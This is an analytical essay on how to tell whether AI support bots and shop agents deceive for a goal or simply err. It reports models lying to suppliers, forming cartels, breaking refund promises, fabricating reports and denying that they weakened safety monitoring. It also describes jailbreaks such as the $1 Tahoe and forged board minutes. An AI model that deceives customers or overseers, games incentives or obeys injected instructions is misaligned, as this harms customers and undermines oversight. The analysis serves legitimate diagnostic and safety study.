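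Some of the deception returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation, but suggests that the model may avoid acts that are easy to detect more than acts that are harmful. If so, the model would be choosing its falsehoods partly by how likely other people were to discover them, which comes close to what Shi and colleagues require.

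The July record for Claude Opus 5 is harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' finding that the model paid customers only $8.54 across six runs of the Arena version, in which several models compete. A shop that openly refused all refunds would have paid even less without deceiving anyone, so the low total shows that Opus 5 was stingy but not that it lied to customers. The competitor quotes it fabricated when dealing with suppliers are better evidence of deception.

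The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 also called that model well aligned, with an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's. Both statements are consistent with the vending results, because a model can be honest in nearly all of the situations a developer samples and still deceive often in one where every dollar counts towards its score.

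Deception wasn't obviously necessary for a good score, either. In the Arena round of 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs and the GPT model broke two.

### Orders from the operator and customers who do not exist

Manthorpe (2026) also reports, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Opus 4.6 was prompted to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. One can argue that a model that then keeps Bonnie's $3.50 is only doing what its operator asked. On this view, a useful tool leaves ethical limits to the operator, and an operator who wanted the refunds paid should have said so in the prompt.

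The argument is good as far as the deployer is concerned. A deployer that really wants to make money by any means is getting what it wants, so the model would be strategically deceiving customers without being misaligned with its deployer. Changing the prompt might then be enough to fix the problem.

Few deployers mean it that literally, though. A manager who tells a shop assistant to do whatever it takes to raise sales would usually be appalled to learn that the assistant had promised refunds and kept the money. The developer's intentions also matter. Anthropic states in its system card that it trained Opus 4.6 to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, and breaking a refund promise to save $3.50 conflicts with that aim.

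Obedience also can't explain why models with the same instructions behave so differently. Opus 4.8 ran the same kind of business and was scored the same way, but the testers found no lies about refunds. In KnownLieBench, GPT-5.5 lied in none of its scored conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half, given the same incentive. The version of the test that orders models to lie helps separate obedience from initiative. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 87% of conversations when ordered to and in 12.5% when it had only an incentive, so its lying depended mostly on the order, much more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's did.

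The other objection is that the models often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model treats Bonnie as part of a program, it arguably isn't trying to mislead anyone, and what it does may be closer to bluffing in a board game than to cheating a customer.

This makes the vending results weaker evidence about how these models treat real customers, though still relevant. A deployed support agent also sees only text from the customer. If a model pays only the customers it believes are real, its honesty toward real customers depends on never mistaking them for simulated ones. Simulation awareness can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishment the simulation might include and decided against collusion.

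Fable 5 also did not consistently treat the simulation as a game. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Deniability is useful only if someone might check, so if the trace reflects what drove the model, it was considering what an observer would believe. Nothing similar appears in the quoted reasoning about Bonnie's refund.

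### False reports under ordinary conditions

Both tests used strongly worded prompts, and a support bot normally works under milder ones. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, compared routine instructions with instructions that gave an agent some reason to deceive. They built 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional fields. The two tasks in a pair had the same facts, files and tools, and differed only in whether they included one of four conditions:

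- *Pressure* threatens something bad, such as replacing the agent if it misses a deadline.
- *Incentive* offers something good, such as a higher ranking.
- *Opportunity* means that nobody will check the work properly.
- *Conflict* makes two demands that pull against each other, such as satisfying a user and reporting the facts.

Some tasks required the agent to use tools and report the results, others to write code, and others to keep an accurate record over a long process. Claude Fable 5 judged whether the agents had deceived anyone, and agreed with the combined verdicts of human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

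The average deception rate across nine models rose from about 10% to 51% in the tool tasks, from about 10% to 37% in the coding tasks and from 31% to 87% in the long tasks. The last column of the table below shows the share due to the incentive, calculated with the formula from four models' rates in the long tasks.

| Model | Routine instructions | With an added condition | Share due to the condition |
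|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% | 97% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% | 97% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 33.1% | 94.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 30% |

Opus 5 gave false or misleading accounts in most of the long tasks even when nothing extra was at stake. Xu and colleagues count these as deception because the agent had received the facts. But they did not separately check what the agent knew, and an agent may lose track of a correction many steps after receiving it. Some of these cases could be plain errors. Or, if training taught the model to make its work look finished, they could come from that motive, which the added conditions only strengthened. Comparing the two versions of the task can't separate these explanations, because the motive would be present in both.

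In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in all seven non-DeepSeek models. Rewarding a support bot for good ratings or closed tickets may therefore be riskier than threatening it with replacement, though both incentives and pressure raised the rate of deception.

Claude Sonnet 5 was tested on both benchmarks. In KnownLieBench, it made false claims in 1.6% of conversations when it had an incentive to deny customers a remedy. In Xu and colleagues' tool tasks, where it usually had a reason to misreport its own work, it deceived in 36.2% of cases with an added condition. The second situation is also common in customer service. When a refund tool returns an error, the agent has to tell the customer that the refund failed, and a model that never invents a refund rule might still say the refund went through.

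Giving a model more reasons to deceive can make it deceive less often. Xu and colleagues gave Opus 5 tool tasks with an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. With the incentive alone, it deceived in 58.7% of cases and refused the task in 24.2%. With all four conditions, it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%, often with a safety warning. The combined conditions probably made the task look like an invitation to cheat, which the model had learned to decline.

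The low scores in KnownLieBench may partly have the same cause, because an instruction to avoid refunds by any means is easy to recognise as suspicious. A model could pass a test with such an extreme prompt and still mislead customers when its prompt merely mentions a target for closed tickets. A company that wants to know whether its bot lies to serve a goal should therefore test it with the targets and phrasing the bot normally works under.

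## Whether errors run in one direction and survive correction

A company that has never run an incentive test can still examine its old chat logs. People who read such logs tend to look at whether the bot's errors all run in the same direction and whether it sticks to a false statement when someone objects. Either pattern can look like evidence of an aim, because accidental errors should run in both directions and an honest speaker should back down, but both patterns also have ordinary causes.

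### Lean and scatter

Suppose a passenger cancels a $200 ticket with the imaginary airline, whose rules entitle her to a $100 refund. The airline puts her question, "How much will I get back?", to three chatbots 100 times each, in a new conversation every time. The first two are language models. One answers $100 in 70 conversations, $200 in 15 and $0 in 15. The other also answers $100 in 70 conversations, but answers $0 in the other 30. The third bot is scripted, and its stored reply was written when such tickets were non-refundable, so it answers $0 every time.

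Statisticians split this kind of error into bias, the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of the answers around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

error = bias² + variance.

| | Average answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs in both directions | $100 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 100% |
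| Errs only by denying | $70 | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 70% |
| Scripted, outdated rule | $0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

The two language models are wrong equally often and by equal amounts, but the second understates the refund by $30 on average. If its wrong answers were equally likely to overstate or understate the refund, all 30 would err in the same direction about once in 540 million trials, so something other than chance is pushing the model towards denial. It could be an instruction to save money, but a search that fetched an old help page in three conversations out of ten would produce the same 30 denials.

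Variance makes up 70% of this bot's error in the last column, even though the bot never errs in the customer's favour, because variance measures how much all the answers differ, including the right ones from the wrong ones. If a bot makes one particular mistake in a fraction *p* of conversations and is otherwise correct, variance makes up 1 − *p* of its error. For example, a bot that cheated one passenger in a hundred, always in the same way, would have a variance share of 99%.

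### Whether models fail coherently

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this split between bias and variance to study how AI systems fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal. The paper calls variance's share of the error "error incoherence", which runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

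They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs checked by unit tests (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on the probability the model gave each option, and two other versions produced similar results.

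The clearest finding was that the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers had a much higher variance share but was about as accurate.

The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they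 improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

In a test with 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* but left the bias unchanged. The airline could similarly take the most common of 32 answers, which would give the right refund almost every time with either language model but never with the scripted bot.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion confuses the technical meaning of "incoherence" with the everyday one. A member of the research team partly agreed in the comments, conceding that some of the writing overstated the implications and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more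 precise name than "incoherence". Another critic, in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and fixes.

In the same comments, the research team says a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want. That is true of a schemer that deceives whenever a given question comes up. But a cautious schemer might deceive only occasionally, and by the arithmetic above, its errors would then have a high variance share. A high variance share in a chatbot's errors therefore can't rule out that the chatbot has an aim.

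The experiments also largely leave out the kind of bias that is most likely in customer service. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe this gap was small in their own tasks, which had known right answers. But they worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the gap would become the main source of error as models improve and other errors shrink. A support bot trained on customers' satisfaction ratings would have a badly specified objective, so its errors might become rarer with each new model but also more one-sided.

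### Consistent errors without an aim

The scripted bot makes the most consistent errors possible, but it isn't pursuing anything. It repeats a sentence that an employee forgot to update. The same point applies to the coherence measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A critic noted that a broken model that always gives one answer would count as extremely coherent, and the researchers accepted this.

Language models also have consistent biases, which can work against the company that deploys them. The study *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* had seven models handle simulated complaints, drawn from 2,500 scenarios about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. The models could offer a goodwill credit of up to $200 per case as an apology, separate from any refund. Under the same rules, Qwen3-32B offered an average of $97.20 in airline complaints, while Llama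 3.3 70B offered $25.90.

These habits were fairly stable. When the researchers ran 100 scenarios five times with each of three models, GPT-5's average offer stayed between $49.40 and $54.70 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's between $40.90 and $49.20, while Qwen3-32B's varied more, from $57.50 to $70.90. Training explains why Llama offers less than Qwen at least as well as a plan to save or spend the company's money would, so the difference doesn't show that either model has such a plan. Further training can also change the offers. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on selected examples of good complaint handling, its average offer fell from $86.25 to $44.59.

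The study does not count unauthorised promises, and the agent was allowed to offer less than $200, even if doing so was unwise. But one of the published conversations contains a promise above the limit. A customer had paid $399 for a lounge membership that did not cover her trip. Qwen3-32B offered her $50, then $200, then $300, then went back to $200, and she said she would dispute the charge with her card company. The agent was inclined to pay, but it did not keep to one amount, and nothing in the conversation suggests that it offered $300 in pursuit of a goal.

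*Project Vend* (2025) found a similar generosity in a real shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, but customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

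Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the new executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful.

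The agent overpromised less when it had to look things up. In the first phase, it tended to answer product requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its prompt told it to check both with its research tools first, and its answers became more realistic. The agent apparently had a habit of promising too much when it hadn't checked, which a procedure could correct. An agent determined to mislead customers about delivery could have ignored what the tools returned.

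### How often real support bots get policy wrong

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Liu and colleagues, who audited 1,000 exchanges between customers and one company's chatbots. People labelled each exchange by how many of the company's policies applied to it and whether the reply was wrong.

| Policies that applied | Exchanges | Wrong replies | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
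| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% | 18.4% |
| Several | 476 | 138 | 29.0% | 79.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 174 | 17.4% | 100% |

The bots went wrong mostly where there were rules to follow, especially where one reply had to respect several. This counts against the idea that support bots mainly make things up where the company has no rule. If they did, the first row should have the highest error rate, but it has by far the lowest. That row has only four errors, but its true rate is unlikely to be much above 5.5%, which is still well below the rate for a single policy.

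The audit can't show how often the bots invented rules, though, because the labellers marked replies only as right or wrong, so a wrongful refusal counts the same as an invented deadline. A bot that mixed up three real rules might have invented a fourth, and that invention would be counted in the third row. In the first row, labellers may have missed some inventions because they had no clear policy to compare the reply with. Many of those 183 exchanges may also have been simple ones in which the bot had no occasion to state a rule.

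Sam's email would probably belong in the first row, because Cursor had no one-device policy, whereas Moffatt asked about a rule that did exist. The Cursor kind of failure seems less typical in these figures, but one company's traffic is weak evidence.

In Liu and colleagues' controlled tests, models also did much worse when one reply had to satisfy several requirements, but the error rate was only 1.33% when a question involved several rules that did not interact. This suggests that the hard part is reconciling the rules. The researchers also put 30 questions to each of three American cities' public chatbots, and 44 of the 90 replies were wrong. Because they designed those questions to be difficult, this is weak evidence of what residents normally experience.

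In the controlled tests, models erred in both directions. Sometimes a model gave out information before the customer had met a condition for receiving it, and sometimes it withheld something it should have provided. The same type of question could make one model too lax and another too strict. If a company found that its own bot erred only towards refusal, that pattern would therefore be specific to the bot, and the company would still have to find out whether a document, a prompt or the model's training caused it.

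### Holding to a false statement

Repeating an error within one conversation differs from repeating it across many. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured whether a model errs the same way in separate attempts, not whether the errors within a single transcript are correlated, as its researchers explained in a reply to RobertM.

One error in a conversation makes similar errors more likely later in it, because a language model receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, as input before it writes each new reply. Once an airline's bot has written "You are not entitled to a refund", its next replies are more likely to agree with that sentence. If it denies the refund five times to the same passenger, the last four denials may result from the first. Asking again in a new conversation, or deleting the first false sentence and letting the model continue, would show how much of the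 persistence came from the transcript.

Anthropic's shop produced an extreme case. The agent had for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent became irritable and threatened to find another restocking service. That night it also wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract.

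The next morning the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. This meeting never took place. The agent gave staff this explanation and went back to normal.

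Anthropic does not know what set this off or how the agent recovered. The agent made a false claim, became hostile when someone questioned it, and gave a cover story, all of which people associate with lying. But its claims were absurd and easy to check, and they brought it no advantage. It also contacted security, which something trying to avoid attention would be very unlikely to do. The agent's notes are the most useful evidence, because they contained the same invented meeting that it described to staff. Someone who is concealing the truth normally keeps one version for private use and gives everyone else another.

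Andon Labs later ran seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, where customers regularly tried to trick the agents. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the agents sometimes gave customers false information, such as the wrong status for an order. Most of the time, they apologised and corrected themselves when someone objected. The company attributes these errors to agents failing to check a claim with a tool or no longer having room in their input for the correct information. The report gives no figures for how often this happened.

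One exception was a GPT-5 agent that told an employee it filled Amazon shopping carts through an internal script, which did not exist. When the employee doubted this and asked whether it was lying, the agent replied that the script ran on a separate server and so would not appear in its list of tools. Asked for details, it gave a name for the script and a full list of inputs. When the employee threatened it with replacement or shutdown, it offered to stop using the script but never admitted that there was none.

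Andon Labs thinks this resembles intentional deception more than the usual errors do. The reply about the separate server is suspicious because it explained away the evidence that would have exposed the claim, but a model continuing a conversation that already treated the script as real would also be likely to write such a reply. The Hangzhou app, by contrast, insisted that a non-existent campus was real but conceded once the user supplied the university's own information. The GPT-5 agent had only an employee's doubts, though checking its own list of tools should have been enough to correct it.

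Two other conversations at Andon Labs are better evidence because they include reasoning traces. In one, an employee asked for the names of a pricing team that did not exist. The agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, wrote in its trace that it had no names and should not fabricate real ones. It then chose four "generic" names and presented them as the team. In the other conversation, an employee asked for a safety inspection report. The agent wrote in its trace that there was no file and that it could not send email, but it replied with a link, a summary of the findings and a claim that it had emailed the PDF.

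The problem appeared in both cases without a long argument. If the traces reflect what drove the replies, the model had detected that the information was missing before it wrote the false sentence. That is stronger evidence than repeating the false claim afterwards would be. The traces don't mention what the employee would come to believe, or any purpose beyond satisfying the request. Andon Labs describes practically all the deception it found as fabricating something to please a customer, and includes these two cases as examples.

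Concealing an action is a more serious sign of misalignment than repeating a claim. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. In customer service, an airline's refund agent might pay the wrong passenger and later tell a supervisor that no payment went out. If the payment record was no longer in the agent's input by then, the denial could be an ordinary confabulation. The airline should therefore check whether the input still contained the record when the agent answered.

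If the record was there, forgetting can't explain the false statement, but misreading still can. Misreading becomes hard to believe if the agent also deleted its note of the payment, or if it told the passenger the truth and only the supervisor something else. If the agent is echoing earlier statements, its errors depend on what has already been said in the conversation. If it says something false only to listeners who could correct or stop it, and not to others who ask the same question, the falsehood follows an incentive. The airline can test for this by changing who asks.

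## One false refund promise with six possible causes

An Amazon agent emailed a customer, Andrew Greenman, that "$179 will be refunded to your original payment within 24-48 hours". Elliott (2026), in *Help! Amazon said "yes" to a $179 refund—and then it said "no"*, reports that the money didn't arrive. Greenman had wanted to return a pair of shoes after an ankle injury. Amazon's executive customer relations later told him that the refund broke its policy because the return window had closed and the shoes came from a third-party seller. After Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted Amazon, it paid the $179 and added a $50 credit. Greenman calls the agent "he", but that doesn't establish whether a person or a program wrote the email.

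Suppose the imaginary airline's bot does the same. A passenger cancels a $200 ticket and asks for her money back, the bot replies "Your refund has been approved", and no money arrives. At least six causes could produce that reply. The search may have fetched an outdated page, or the model may have made up information it didn't have. The passenger may have talked the bot into it, or the airline may have told the bot to say it. Feedback training may have taught the model to placate people. Or the model may have promised the refund while planning not to pay.

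### Five records

To find the cause, the airline would need:

1. the system prompt as it stood that day;
2. the text that the search retrieved, with the date of each page;
3. the full conversation, including every request the bot sent to a tool and what came back;
4. the reasoning trace, if the model wrote one;
5. reruns of the same input on the same version of the model, some unchanged and some with one thing altered, such as an incentive removed from the prompt.

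The investigation should start with the tool requests, because the bot's statement may have been true. If the bot did approve the refund and the payment then failed, the airline has a payment problem. Something like this may have happened to Greenman, whose agent said Amazon was re-issuing his refund because of a "system" issue.

An outdated page is the easiest cause to confirm. The retrieved page was written before the airline changed its refund rule, and it still lists refunds as available until departure. The chatbot repeats the promise in nearly every rerun and stops when someone removes the page.

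If the model filled a gap, the retrieved text contains nothing about this kind of ticket, and neither the prompt nor the passenger's messages explain the promise. The bot will often approve the refund in some reruns and refuse it in others. But a model can also fill the same gap the same way every time, so the missing text is better evidence than inconsistent reruns.

If an instruction from the airline caused the promise, it is in the system prompt, but it may not mention refunds. A line telling the bot to end every complaint with good news could have the same effect, and the airline might only discover this by deleting the line and rerunning the conversation.

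Placation is harder to detect because the incentive comes from the model's training. The input includes the correct page, the prompt is harmless, and the model gives the correct rule when asked neutrally. The airline would have to test whether the passenger's tone changes the answer. If the bot refuses a calm passenger a refund but approves one for an angry passenger with the same ticket, it has probably learned the kind of sycophancy that satisfaction ratings reward. Only the developer can check which answers the training rewarded.

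A plan not to pay takes the most evidence to establish. The plan has to appear in the trace before the bot makes the promise. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, the model that kept $3.50 from a customer seems to have found its reason afterwards. The tool record should also show that the bot could have paid. The bot's later behavior may be evidence too. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers in the same simulation and denied it several simulated months later. Confusion would be a poor explanation if the airline's bot told the passenger that her money was on its way while its own notes recorded a decision to keep it.

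The table gives the label that each view would attach to each cause, and the repair I would expect to work.

| Cause | Malfunction view | Company-failed view | Training view | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | Malfunction | Left an old page in the collection | Not misaligned | Delete the page and date the others |
| Filled gap | Malfunction (confabulation) | Let the bot answer without a source | Slightly misaligned, if it could have admitted ignorance | Make it cite a rule or pass the case on |
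| Customer's manipulation | Malfunction at most | Set no limits on what the bot could offer | Misaligned only if training made it too compliant | Put limits in the software |
| Company's order | No malfunction | Deceived its own customer | Not misaligned with the company | Change the prompt |
| Placation | Malfunction | Bought or trained an unsuitable model | Misaligned | Change the rewards or the model |
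| Plan not to pay | Misalignment | Gave the bot unsupervised control of refunds | Seriously misaligned | Withdraw the bot and take payments out of its hands |

In most of these cases, the software could catch the false sentence by blocking any message that calls a refund approved unless the refund tool has confirmed it. This would protect passengers but leave the underlying cause in place. A bot that had learned to placate people might instead write "You should see your money soon", which a filter looking for the word "approved" would miss.

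### When the customer writes the promise

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, began playing with its chatbot. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the episode to Chris White, a software engineer who noticed that the chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and asked the chatbot for a Python script. It wrote one, and his screenshots of the exchange spread.

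Another visitor, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to "agree with anything the customer says" and to end each response by calling it a legally binding offer, "no takesies backsies", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The chatbot then accepted his offer of $1 for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, in a reply quoted by Futurism that included the phrase he had dictated. The offer wasn't legally binding, according to Business Insider.

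Colin Fraser's approach was less conspicuous. The Decoder reports that he posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot lowered the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and offered extras, including a weekend at a resort. A 7% discount is not unusual for a car dealer, so someone who saw only the final price might not suspect a trick.

Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that site. Fullpath's chief executive said the logs showed that people had tried for hours and that the chatbot had resisted many attempts. Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that it often refused. The screenshots that went viral showed successful attempts, so they are a bad guide to how easily people succeeded.

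Journalists at the Wall Street Journal went further and forged documents. In November 2025 they took over testing of Claudius, the shop agent from Project Vend, which ran a vending machine in their newsroom with instructions to make a profit. Nearly 70 journalists negotiated with it, according to Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. When a colleague then cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

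The second version used a newer model and had a chief executive agent to supervise it, and for a while it refused such requests. Long came back with a PDF about the company's legal purpose and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed this and made everything free again.

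Anthropic had brought the journalists in to attack the system, so the case doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would succeed. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent's input had filled up with old conversations, which made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the one it sells. But the case does show why an investigator needs the full conversation. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists the zero prices, the purchases and the losses, but leaves out the forged minutes. Anyone who read only that summary would probably conclude that the agent had broken down by itself.

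Manipulation belongs in a third category because the aim behind the failure is the customer's, whereas a malfunction has no aim. A broad definition of misalignment could still include the Chevrolet chatbot, since it competently did something the dealership did not want. But it took its objective from Bakke's message, and there is no reason to think it would have offered the next visitor a Tahoe for $1. It also did not deceive Bakke, who had written the crucial phrase himself.

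Bakke's trick might have worked even if the dealership's documents were perfect and the model had no hidden aim, because customers' orders and the company's orders both reach the model as text. This problem therefore needs a different repair. A minimum price enforced by the software would hold whatever the model accepted. For the vending machine, someone could have checked the board's decision through a channel the journalists did not control.

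Manipulation and placation are hard to tell apart because a model that tends to accommodate customers, like Anthropic's shop agent, is also easier to trick. The best way to separate them is to look at what the customer contributed. If an upset passenger pleads for a refund without supplying a forged document or giving the bot new instructions, and the bot gives in, the airline can't blame her for the failure.

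Customers can also get an unauthorised offer without apparently tricking the chatbot. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a BMW owner whose dealer's chatbot offered him enough for his car to cover his loan. The dealer soon phoned to withdraw it. Hughes portrays the owner as a pleased customer and calls the offer reasonable, which makes this case a much better candidate for an ordinary error than the $1 Tahoe.

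### How much each piece of evidence is worth

Once the airline has ruled out manipulation, it may want to know how likely it is that an error served one of the bot's goals. A false denial, such as telling a passenger who is owed $100 that she is owed nothing, is the simplest example because it clearly favours the airline. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real support bots.

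This example assumes odds of 1 to 99 that an error served a goal, so out of 10,000 errors, 100 served a goal and 9,900 didn't. It also assumes that 95% of the errors with a goal are denials that favour the company, compared with 50% of the others, and that when the airline removes an incentive from the prompt, the denials stop in 80% of the cases with a goal and 5% of those without.

| Errors that remain | With a goal | Without a goal | Probability of a goal |
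|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Denials that favour the company | 95 | 4,950 | 1.9% |
| Those that also vanish without the incentive | 76 | 247.5 | 23.5% |

The same calculation in odds is

(1/99) × (95/50) × (80/5) = 30.4/99.

The denial favours the company, but this raises the probability that a goal caused it only to about 2%, because half of ordinary errors favour the company too. The rerun is much stronger evidence. The denials stopped when the airline removed the incentive, and ordinary errors seldom do. This raises the probability to about 25%, so a goal is still unlikely. If the denials had continued, the probability would have dropped to 0.4%.

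Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether there was a goal. Among ordinary errors, this means that denials that favour the company are no more likely than other errors to vanish in the rerun. That could easily be false. For example, a confusing paragraph about the cost of refunds could cause denials that favour the company and disappear when the paragraph is removed. If 20% of ordinary denials vanished for reasons like this, instead of 5%, the final probability would be about 7%.

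Counting repetitions as separate evidence is a worse mistake. Treating five denials in one conversation as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 95/50, would raise the probability from 1% to 20%. But the last four may just follow from the first, in which case they add almost no evidence.

The airline also needs enough reruns. If its bot wrongly denies refunds in 2% of conversations, there is about a 36% chance that 50 reruns will include no wrongful denials. Roughly 150 reruns would bring that chance below 5%.

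The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. The same two pieces of evidence take someone from odds of 1 to 999 to a probability of about 3%, but from odds of 1 to 9 to 77%. An airline should therefore start with higher odds if its model often lies under an incentive in published tests than if it almost never does.

### What companies publish afterwards

Outsiders can seldom do this calculation, because companies rarely release the records. Popchanovska and colleagues note that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal documents, while lawsuits, regulators' orders, settlements and public statements are more visible. They added nine types of response, including product restrictions, legal action, financial measures and denials, to an existing list of safeguards. These nine made up 37% to 42% of the labels in each of their three collections. They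 used one news article per entry, so their data would miss a technical report that a company published later.

Fullpath, however, let a reporter see some of its logs, which supported its claim that the chatbot had mostly resisted manipulation. Anthropic described its shop agent's tools and note-keeping in detail, but that was a research project meant partly to find embarrassing failures. An airline has less reason to publish its bot's mistakes and some good reasons not to, since conversations contain personal data and a published prompt helps people who, like Chris Bakke, try to trick the bot.

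For Air Canada and Cursor, outsiders have mainly a piece of the conversation, supplied in both cases by the customer. Neither company has published any of the five records. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, the tribunal found negligence easily because Air Canada did not explain its chatbot's error.

The silence about what caused the chatbot's reply is only weak evidence that the error served a goal. If companies publish nothing after 90% of ordinary errors and 95% of errors that served a goal (again, invented figures), silence raises the probability that an error served a goal from 1% to less than 1.1%. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had better grounds for a similar inference about the bereavement fare, when it assumed that any evidence Air Canada had withheld would not have helped the airline.

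If Air Canada's chatbot gave a stored reply, Moffatt's prompting could not have produced the false promise, and neither could any cause that requires a language model. The airline is also unlikely to have ordered the promise, since it fought the refund. That would leave outdated or mistaken text as the cause. PYMNTS called the policy "fabricated" in July 2026, but no published record shows that a model made it up.

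At Cursor, manipulation is unlikely, because a customer who wanted to use three machines had no reason to coax the bot into a one-device rule. Placation is also a poor fit, because the rule was bound to annoy the customer. One Slashdot commenter described the email as the most plausible text that would "satisfy" the user, meaning make him go away. That would give the bot a goal of closing the conversation, but no published evidence favors this explanation over an ordinary error. The refund and Truell's denial that the policy existed also make an order from the company improbable. The most likely causes are therefore a gap and a misleading document.
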